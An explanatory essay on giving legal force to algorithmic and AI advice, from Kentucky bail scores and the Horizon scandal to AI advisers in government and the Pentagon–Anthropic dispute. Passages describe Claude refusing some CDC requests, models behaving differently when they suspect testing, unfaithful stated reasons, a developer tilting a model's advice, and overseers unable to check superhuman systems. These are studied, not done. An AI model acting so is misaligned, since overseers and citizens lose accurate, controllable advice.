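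Even that may be too high, since some judges did not hear the risk level until the law required it. Albright estimated that judges had used the level in about 80% of cases, based on the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. With this adjustment, the recommendation raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. For defendants with a risk score of 14, that share was 16%, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

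Both findings can be true, mainly because they measure different things. Stevenson and Doleac counted everyone who left jail, including people who paid. Albright counted decisions not to demand payment. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, those decisions rose by about 15 points from 31%. Combining the two studies gives a rough picture of 100 such defendants, though their samples differ somewhat:

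| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Released without money bail | 31 | 46 |
| Paid money bail and left jail | 32 | 21 |
| Stayed in jail | 37 | 33 |

Most of the people whom judges newly excused from paying would have managed to pay anyway. The law saved them money, but it led to the release of only about four more people in every hundred from jail.

The 40% increase near the cut-off is also easy to misread. It is relative to a base of 16%, so almost four in five of those defendants still faced money bail. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial rise in releases without bail had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they don't cover the later years.

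Albright thinks the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters notice when a released defendant commits a crime but seldom notice when a harmless one stays in jail. Once the legislature has recommended release, a judge can point to the law if the defendant commits a crime. As evidence, Albright looked at people with no risk factors who were accused of minor offences. Judges could see without a score that these defendants were low risk, yet releases without money bail still rose by about 15 points. That makes it unlikely that judges were simply learning something new from the score. But nobody observed the judges' motives, and a judge who felt she ought to respect the legislature's wishes would have behaved the same way.

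### Release without a judge

Between 2013 and 2017 Kentucky's courts phased in a program at the fourth degree. It automatically released defendants who scored below 8 on a newer scale from 2 to 12 and whose only charges were certain non-violent misdemeanours, such as shoplifting or driving without insurance. About a fifth of cases qualified. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, compared qualifying and non-qualifying cases before and after each county joined.

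Release with no financial conditions rose by 50.5 percentage points from 19.8%. Over half of that increase replaced *unsecured bail*, under which people leave jail at once and owe money only if they break the conditions. Money bail fell by about 21 points from 33%, a drop of nearly two-thirds. The 2011 presumption had cut it by roughly a fifth, though that figure also covers defendants facing more serious charges.

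Eligible defendants spent over 40% less time in jail. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase that could be chance. For each extra missed court date, defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail. Legislators or voters should decide whether that trade-off is good, but the program did what its designers intended far more reliably than the presumption had.

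Kentucky has not extended automatic release to serious charges. The Kentucky Legislature's *House Bill 327* (2026) would restrict money bail to certain high-risk defendants and create a separate hearing for detaining people without bail. Its last recorded step was a referral to a House committee in January 2026.

### Are overrides any good?

Judges who override an algorithm's recommendation may know something the algorithm leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

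A judge may override the default because she wants to release more people, or fewer, so the researchers held that preference constant. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they compared her 80 with the 80 with the lowest risk scores, and asked which group would miss court or be arrested less often. Nobody knows what a defendant in jail would have done if released, but cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

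On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points (15%) more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so they probably made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges jailed more of the low-risk defendants they saw next.

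These results are a good argument against letting every judge override a score for any reason. If the only aim were to reduce misconduct at the current release rate, this city would do better on average by always following the algorithm. But it would lose the contribution of the best judges. Reserving overrides for them would be hard, because the estimates show how many judges beat the algorithm but are too imprecise to identify most of them individually.

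The study also doesn't show how many people a city should release, because it compares judges with the algorithm only at the release rate each judge had already chosen. A legislature that abolished overrides would impose the designers' cut-off as well as their predictions. Bail suits this kind of test unusually well, since the law in that city gives judges one measurable aim. Sentencing has several aims, and a judge who departs from a prediction of reoffending may be pursuing one of the others. Overrides also protect against a program that has gone wrong, but the algorithm in the study worked as intended, so the average quality of overrides there reveals little about how valuable that protection is.

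### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

British courts gave legal force to the output of a faulty program. Under a 1984 law, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this requirement. It thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry, and that proving a complex system reliable was becoming impractical. Parliament agreed, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't, an older rule they had applied to devices such as traffic lights.

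The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office made them cover cash shortfalls with their own money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted about 700 people on the basis of Horizon's figures. Cases brought by other authorities took the total above 900.

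In principle, the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In practice, the presumption moved much of the work to the defence:

1. Horizon showed a shortfall, and the court presumed that Horizon was right.
2. The missing money then needed an explanation, and the likeliest one seemed to be that the subpostmaster had taken it.
3. The defendant could answer the presumption with evidence that Horizon was faulty.
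4. That evidence was in error logs and technical records that Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

Subpostmasters could see that their figures didn't add up but couldn't inspect the Horizon software to find out why. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for information about Horizon's faults. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a report on a Horizon bug, but the defence never saw it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

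In 2019, in a case that 555 claimants brought against the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had treated the shortfalls Horizon reported as unquestionable losses and had left defendants to prove that no money was missing. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law that cancelled hundreds of the remaining convictions.

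The presumption was not the only cause. The defendants most needed access to the records. Prosecutors have a duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence, and if the Post Office had disclosed the bugs it knew about, defendants would have had evidence to rebut the presumption. The 1984 rule would not necessarily have saved them, because a witness could often satisfy it by stating that the computer had been working, and Fujitsu employees did testify that Horizon was reliable.

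In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed to the Ministry of Justice that anyone relying on a computer system's output should first disclose its known faults, audits and security record. They would have to prove the system reliable only if those documents raised doubts, so routine evidence such as a till receipt would not always need a full technical inquiry. In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on replacing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested treating the output of specialised software differently from text messages, photographs and breath tests. The call for evidence closed that April, and ministers had not changed the presumption by the end of the year.

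### A formula for interest rates

In November 2015 the US House of Representatives voted 241 to 185 for a bill that would have made the Federal Reserve publish a formula for setting interest rates. The Federal Reserve would have had to send Congress the formula within 48 hours of each rate decision and explain how it differed from a reference formula written into the bill. Congress's auditors would have checked its compliance. The bill also included a comply-or-explain rule, which let the Federal Reserve depart from its formula if market conditions changed, as long as it explained why.

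The reference formula came from the economist John Taylor, who proposed it in 1993. If *π* is inflation over the past year and *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain, the interest rate should be

*π* + 0.5(*π* − 2) + 0.5*y* + 2.

With inflation at 2% and output at its sustainable level, the formula gives 4%. With inflation at 5% and output unchanged, it gives 5 + 1.5 + 0 + 2 = 8.5%.

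Supporters thought a published formula would make rates more predictable and help Congress see when the Federal Reserve was drifting from its goals. Taylor argued that the Federal Reserve had kept rates well below those his formula prescribed between 2003 and 2005, and so fed the housing boom that ended in the financial crisis. Supporters could later point to the end of 2021 as well, when inflation was above 5% and the Federal Reserve was still holding its rate near zero.

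Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, warned that the bill would severely damage the economy. She argued, among other things, that no simple formula can allow for everything that matters in a crisis. If inflation is 1% and output is 6% too low, Taylor's formula gives −0.5%, which is little help to a central bank that can't cut its rate much below zero. Nobody can observe the sustainable level of output either, and an error of 2% in estimating it moves the answer by one percentage point. The 2 at the end of the formula is the normal interest rate after inflation, but by 2015 many economists thought that rate had fallen well below 2%. Opponents also feared that audits would let politicians pressure the bank over individual decisions.

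The bill's supporters could reply that the Federal Reserve would choose its own formula and could change it. That answers much of Yellen's objection but weakens the bill, because the Fed could always comply by rewriting its formula, much as British chancellors have met their fiscal targets by replacing them. The reference formula would have been harder to avoid, since the Fed would have had to explain every difference from it.

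The White House threatened a veto, and the Senate never voted on the bill. Since 2017 the Federal Reserve has usually compared its interest rate with several formulas in its reports to Congress, though no law requires this. It left the comparison out in February 2022, when the formulas gave much higher rates than its own, and restored it that June, after it had begun raising rates.

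## How each device would work with advice from AI systems

Taylor's formula answers one question from a few inputs. An AI model can advise on almost anything, give reasons in plain language and answer follow-up questions, so a law could apply any of the devices now used for human experts' advice to AI advice. Such a law would be unnecessary if leaders followed good AI advice anyway.

### Whether good advice needs a law

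Shulman made that case in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He imagined AI advisers that anyone can consult and whose good track record is plain to see. A politician who rejected their advice and was proved wrong would "look much worse to the voters", who would know she had ignored the best available estimate. She could cite the advice if she followed it and a controversial decision went badly.

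His main example was COVID-19, which he thought had cost more than $10 trillion. At several points, he argued, officials had private reasons to make the wrong choice:

- Local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news to protect their careers. An honest AI adviser would have warned national leaders, and would have given local officials cover for raising the alarm.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped other American laboratories from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. An adviser the president trusted could have told him that the delay threatened his re-election.
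- The US government paid for vaccines before trials had finished, but Shulman thought it should have spent at least ten times more. Officials feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that failed.

Wiblin objected that answering some social questions requires experiments, and that people often distrust sources with excellent records. Politics is also a contest for power, so the president's opponents could have asked their own AI advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election.

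Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, so forecasting can be improved. Leaders could use advisers that their own allies had built or checked, without first convincing the public. Sabotage benefits those behind it only when voters blame the wrong party, and he thought it would matter enormously if even 5% of voters took honest AI advice on whom to blame. He conceded that people like news that flatters their side and may choose AI that does the same, but his best guess was that the truth would usually prevail.

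The argument works best where leaders are ignorant or afraid of blame. It works less well for base closures, where better advice would not have stopped members of Congress from protecting their local bases. An AI adviser that helps a president get re-elected may make things worse, since it might recommend the cheap credit that Nixon wanted before the 1972 election. Laws that protect politicians from temptation, or from well-organised groups that stand to lose from a policy, would still be useful.

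### Lessons from administrative law

American law on government agencies offers one way to limit the force of AI advice. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies it to a narrow question, which is when AI systems should help to write the rules for AI. Agencies know more than the legislators who created them and the judges who review them, and they may drift from their purpose. Caputo expects AI systems to present both problems, and draws these lessons:

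- *Limited purposes.* Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must speak very clearly if it wants the agency to settle a major question. An AI system may need an equally specific task.
- *Reserved decisions.* Humans might keep some matters for themselves or direct the AI closely, for example on the military use of autonomous AI.
- *Required reasons.* The AI should explain its decisions and follow a set procedure, so that people can check how it reached a conclusion even if they can't judge the conclusion itself.
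- *Public comment.* The AI should have to consider and answer comments from the people affected, who often have local knowledge.

Under Caputo's approach, an AI system could research and propose a threshold for how dangerous a model must look before an AI company runs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. When an AI system allocates safety testers' time, he would ask for explanations, and for human approval only of very large shifts.

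Caputo, who calls his analysis preliminary, thinks AI could be easier to supervise than an agency. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and read the notes it writes while reasoning, whereas a judge can't observe an official's thinking. This advantage depends on how well those methods work. Public comment becomes less informative if one company can use AI to submit ten thousand comments under different names.

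### Decisions that only humans may make

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a firmer limit, a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgments that nobody can fully specify in advance. It says a human must take part in each of these decisions, however good the AI is, because the public can punish or remove a person and software can't bear responsibility.

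They expect the pressure to delegate to grow as AI improves, because officials will find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right. Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts proved unlawful, and it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable.

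Engin and colleagues answer three objections:

- Humans write the rules that the software applies. But these decisions are the ones for which rules written in advance are inadequate.
- A second AI system could check the first. That makes the chain longer without putting a responsible person at the end of it.
- Software can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but reply that it improves the decision without settling who answers for it.

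The history of accountability they give raises a difficulty. They note that a minister traditionally answered for every decision made under her authority. Those decisions must have included thousands she never saw, and a law could make her answer for an AI system's decisions in the same way. They could reply, with support from Robodebt, that a civil servant used to make each decision the minister never saw, and that somebody could question him about it.

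The boundary of the core is a bigger problem. NICE's recommendations can decide whether a patient lives, so "irreversible consequences" alone could cover much of health policy. Engin and colleagues let specialists in each field set that boundary. Requiring a human decision can also hurt the people the rule should protect. Kentucky's judges, for example, kept low-risk defendants in jail whom an automatic rule later released. A narrower core would let software release someone or grant a benefit, but require a human to jail someone or refuse a benefit.

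### Overseers who know far less than the adviser

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that oversight has always assumed that overseers are roughly as capable as the people they oversee. A central bank publishes its reasons, answers questions from legislators and can lose its leaders when their terms end. If its reasons are obscure, legislators and their staff economists can still see whether inflation is on target and press for a new governor. Rost thinks these checks would all fail together if the adviser were far more capable than its overseers at everything, because each check depends on the overseers' ability to judge its work.

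Rost's argument challenges Shulman's reliance on a visible record. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People needn't understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its results. Rost argues that they couldn't do this with a vastly more capable system, because it would change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. The system could also influence the measures by which people judge it.

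Rost anticipates the objection that a superhuman system was bound to fail standards designed for humans. He replies that the standards aren't rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results under them. But he also calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the adviser independently, so oversight fails at that point almost by definition.

The remaining question is which subjects reach that point. Voters can notice 9% inflation without understanding monetary theory, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Rost suggests limiting an AI system's authority to areas where people can judge the results, and having several systems check one another. The decision to go to war would be a poor candidate, because governments make it rarely and learn the result too late.

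### Consulting and explaining

With AI, a duty to consult would take very little time to meet. The British drugs council needed months to review cannabis, but a model can produce advice in minutes, so a minister could no longer say she had no time to consult. She could question the model for as long as she liked, and so could her opponents if they had access to the same one.

Consulting a model is quick, which also makes the process easy to manipulate. British ministers asked the drugs council about cannabis three times and got the same answer. A minister could ask a model fifty times in an afternoon, change the wording each time and publish only the answer she liked. To prevent this, the law would have to specify the model, its version and its instructions, and require her to publish every question and answer. Human advisers can also draw attention to a problem by resigning, as five members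 of the drugs council did after David Nutt's dismissal, but a minister could switch to a model whose answers she preferred without prompting any resignations.

A duty to explain works only if readers can tell good reasons from bad ones. A minister who wants to reject advice can have a model write a fluent justification with dozens of references, so a long, polished justification is no longer evidence that someone took care over it. American courts already tend to favour agencies with long records, and an agency could now produce thousands of pages with little effort. But critics can also use AI to check those pages.

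The law could also require better explanations, with a numerical prediction in every refusal that anyone could later compare with what happened. British ministers' 2015 explanation lacked an estimate of lost apprenticeships, which a model could have given them in minutes.

### When most recommendations take effect unread

Default force depends on somebody having time to object. The 2005 base closure commission had to judge 190 proposals only once, but an AI system could send a ministry that many every month.

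Suppose a model sends a ministry 200 recommendations a month, and each takes effect after 30 days unless an official blocks it. Studying one properly takes a working day, and the ministry can spare 20 working days a month. Officials therefore study 20, and the other 180 take effect unread. The officials have the formal right to block all 200, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms the model has real authority over at least 90% of them.

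Suppose that 3% of the recommendations, or six a month, are harmful, and that officials always recognise a harmful one when they study it. If they pick their 20 at random, they will find an average of 0.6 harmful ones a month, and none in about 53% of months. The law could change the fallback so that a recommendation lapses unless an official has studied and approved it.

| Unread recommendations | Good ones in effect | Harmful ones in effect |
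|---|---|---|
| Take effect | 194 | 5.4 |
| Lapse | 19.4 | 0 |

*Average per month in the invented example.*

Default force adds 174.6 good recommendations and 5.4 harmful ones, or about 32 good ones for each harmful one. It is worth having if a harmful recommendation does less than about 32 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may well be true for repairing potholes, but it is much less likely for closing hospitals.

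If officials had to sign all 200 recommendations, they would have 48 minutes for each. They would probably sign most of them, which Engin and colleagues would call nominal oversight. Choosing the 20 carefully would be better, but if the model ranks its own recommendations by importance, officials may never see the mistakes it failed to detect.

A second model could help. Suppose it checks all 200 and flags 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the good ones. Officials then have about 15 to study, and only 1.2 harmful ones a month get through. If the second model tends to miss the same problems as the first and flags only 20% of the harmful ones, 4.8 get through, which is not much better than if officials chose at random. Engin and colleagues object to making an AI system the final reviewer of AI, but they accept software that picks out cases for people to decide.

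### Delegation and the limits of testing

Delegation would remove even the chance to block a recommendation. Legislatures control expert bodies partly by choosing and replacing their leaders, and Rost points out that they have no equivalent way to control an expert that isn't a person. A law would need to name an official who is accountable for the system and can switch it off. In the United States, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss that official at will if the system made binding rules.

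Speed is another difficulty. The Federal Reserve normally decides on interest rates eight times a year, while software could change a price or a permit every minute. As Engin and colleagues put it, a parliament that reviews such a system once a session is reading a historical record. Delegation is therefore safer where the goal is measurable, results arrive quickly and officials can undo mistakes, as with the timing of traffic lights.

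A model with a perfect test score could still make serious errors in use, which matters because supporters of binding force or delegation will probably cite test results. If a model makes no serious errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At 200 recommendations a month, that would mean about 24 serious errors a year.

This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Some recent models have said during a test that they suspected they were being tested. The suspicion may not have improved their behaviour, but good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of what it will do when it believes a decision is real.

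A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so reading them doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. These were early models, but the experiment shows why a convincing explanation doesn't prove how a model reached its answer. Holding an AI system to its original reasons, as the *Chenery* rule does with agencies, gives little protection if those reasons didn't produce the advice.

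Agencies that share an AI adviser would also share its errors. Suppose 100 agencies each have their own human adviser, who gets 5% of questions wrong independently of the others. On a typical question, about five agencies get bad advice, and they may notice by comparing it with the advice the other 95 received. If all 100 instead use one model that gets 1% of questions wrong, the average falls to one agency per question, but each error reaches all 100 at once, and no agency has correct advice to compare it with. Horizon's faults affected Post Office branches all over Britain because the branches used the same system. Binding force would make such an error harder to stop, because no agency could lawfully refuse the advice.

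### Albania's AI minister

Albania has already given an AI system a minister's title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that the system, Diella, would join his cabinet and oversee all public tenders. Until then Diella had been a digital assistant that helped citizens obtain official documents. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", at a time when several former ministers were in prison or on trial. Sceptics noted that he had given no details of human oversight.

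The president's decrees made Rama responsible for the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those provisions, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure without legal authority. In October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request. The court said in its announcement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

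The court published its full reasons in November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program for processing data in public tenders, with no legal personality, and so neither a minister nor a ministry. That finding is largely why Rama was able to keep Diella. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the provisions.

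There is no sign that Diella decides any tenders in late 2026. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* (2026) reported that Rama presented a new procurement model on 17 November. According to the government's account, MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, humans will still make the decisions, and work on the new electronic system is only about to start. Diella is "being prepared" to help with technical specifications, price limits and the assessment of bids. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into tenders by next autumn, according to MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

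Diella may not be the system that eventually handles tenders. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, expects the state's information technology agency, which built Diella, to buy a different system, and considers Rama's announcement close to public relations. The news site 24 Orë, citing the investigative network OCCRP, reported that the agency is under investigation over rigged tenders.

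Albania's procurement law, amended in 2024, already allows AI to help draft tender documents and monitor contracts. It also allows AI to automate the suspension and resumption of a tender after a complaint, which could give a program's output an immediate legal effect. Brojka finds that the amendments don't settle which institution is liable if the system goes wrong. She also warns that a model trained on tenders that officials had rigged would keep favouring the same companies.

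## Whether legal force for AI advice would hand power to developers

A model trained on rigged tenders would favour the wrong companies even if its developer didn't intend it, and a developer could also introduce that bias deliberately. If the model's advice had legal force, its unelected developer would gain influence over public decisions.

### The argument step by step

1. A law attaches a consequence to whatever the model recommends.
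2. The recommendation depends on the model's training, its standing instructions, later updates and the terms on which officials may use it.
3. The developer controls all of these.
4. The developer can therefore move policy as far as the override rule allows.

The first step is true by definition, and the second is certain. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. A developer's settings can also obstruct government work unintentionally. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's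 requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

The third step depends on how the system is set up. A developer that provides a model over the internet can change it overnight. If a government runs its own copy, writes the instructions and decides when to replace the model, the developer controls only the training, though that may still be enough to bias the model's advice.

The fourth step depends on whether anyone would notice the developer skewing the advice. Suppose a ministry uses a model to set the size of grants, and officials step in only when an amount looks more than 10% wrong. The developer could make the model add 5% to every grant for applicants who buy its software, and no official would object. If those applicants would otherwise have received £1 billion a year, they would get an extra £50 million a year.

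An auditor who looked at many grants together could catch this. If honest recommendations typically miss the right amount by about 10% in either direction, the average error across 400 of them would typically be only

10% / √400 = 0.5%,

so a 5% tilt would stand out. But the auditor would need an independent estimate of the right amounts, and a ministry that had one might not need the model.

### Credit ratings

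Private companies' judgments have had legal force before. A credit rating is a company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating companies' manuals classed as speculative. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but only if the rating came from an agency it recognised. Many other rules copied this approach.

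*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, by the economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan (2010), measured the effect of giving an agency's ratings legal force. The Canadian agency DBRS was already publishing ratings when the commission recognised it in 2003. After that, if DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies did, the company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $3.9 million a year on $1 billion of debt. The company was no safer than before, but DBRS's rating now counted under the rules, so the agency had gained power over what companies paid to borrow.

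Since the 1970s the sellers of bonds have paid for most ratings, and they can take their business to whichever agency is most generous. An agency that rated too generously would normally lose investors' trust. But investors who needed an AAA rating to satisfy a regulation had a reason to buy the bond even if they doubted the rating. Marcus Opp, Christian Opp and Milton Harris modelled this in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013) and found that if the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency does best to stop investigating and hand out high ratings. This is the opposite of Gilligan and Krehbiel's result because the agency earns a fee for the grade, whereas their committee cares about the policy and so has a better reason to investigate when it has more power.

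In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave AAA ratings, their top grade, to many bonds backed by American home loans. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012) studied 916 related securities and found that a leading agency had often given AAA ratings to a larger share of a deal than its own model supported. The deals where the agency exceeded its model the most were later downgraded most severely. Weak lending standards and falling house prices also caused the losses, but the commission concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the agencies.

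In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove their reliance on credit ratings from their rules. Bank regulators replaced the ratings test in 2012 with a requirement that banks judge for themselves whether a borrower can repay. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still removing references to ratings from its rules in 2023. Legal force had helped make the use of ratings a habit, which continued after that force was removed. The three largest rating agencies have kept about 95% of the market, and many private investment funds still use ratings to limit what their managers may buy.

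Finding a replacement was also difficult. State insurance regulators, whom the federal order didn't cover, had started paying the investment firm Pimco in 2009 to estimate losses on mortgage bonds. This removed the sellers' influence but made the regulators depend on a different private company. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013) that by 2012 insurers had to hold only about a fifth of the capital that ratings would have required, and had begun buying much riskier bonds. Pimco's estimates weren't the only cause, because the regulators had also chosen to require only enough capital to cover expected losses.

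If the government paid for AI advice, the developer would avoid the conflict of interest that rating agencies have when the issuers they rate pay them. But it would still have a financial interest in energy policy, copyright, military spending and the regulation of AI itself, and it would still sell to many of the companies its model might assess.

### Limits on giving public power to private companies

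The US Constitution limits Congress's power to let private parties make rules for others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of most miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers could impose terms on competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs. Four years later it upheld a new coal law under which local boards of producers proposed prices and a government commission set them.

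The most recent case concerned an arrangement that comes close to giving a private calculation default force. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies to subsidise service for schools, libraries, rural areas and poor households. A private non-profit company forecasts each quarter how much money the programme will need, and under FCC rules the forecast counts as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. Justice Kagan reasoned that the FCC supervises the company and keeps the final decision. The dissenters mostly objected to how much power Congress had given the FCC.

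Default force for a developer's model has a good chance of surviving a court challenge in the United States if an official can reject or change each recommendation. Binding force would be much riskier. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the rules only if they conflicted with the statute. Within about six weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change the rules.

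This test concerns formal authority. If the FCC always let the 14 days pass, the company would have most of the real authority. It is also unclear how the test applies to software. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, point out that such doctrines assume that decision-makers are human. If an agency owns and runs a model, a court may well treat it as the agency's tool, like a spreadsheet. A court would find it harder to take that view if the developer could still alter the model, especially if the model advised on rules for the developer's competitors.

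### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how much power a developer has over a government that uses its model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

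The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to use the armed forces within the law, and that a supplier may not add further limits. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Anthropic that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. Officials also worried about depending on a single company. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, described his alarm after the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, asking "what if this software went down" or refused a task during the next operation (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that military decisions belong to the government and that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

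On 27 February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from dealing with the company, and in March he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in this case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic could carry out the interference the Pentagon feared. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see how officials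 use it. Each new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests it first. The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law in that case, which covers manipulation by "any person", requires no bad motive. Anthropic denied having a remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour with every new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, an industry group that had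 supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that her reading would protect suppliers who openly state and enforce their terms.

The rulings concern different laws, so they conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted.

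The second designation was still in force in November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

Both sides had leverage. Anthropic could refuse two uses because the Pentagon had come to rely on its product and was slow to replace it. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through the switch in June, four months after Trump's order. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. The government could take business away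 from Anthropic and threaten to compel its cooperation under emergency powers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation.

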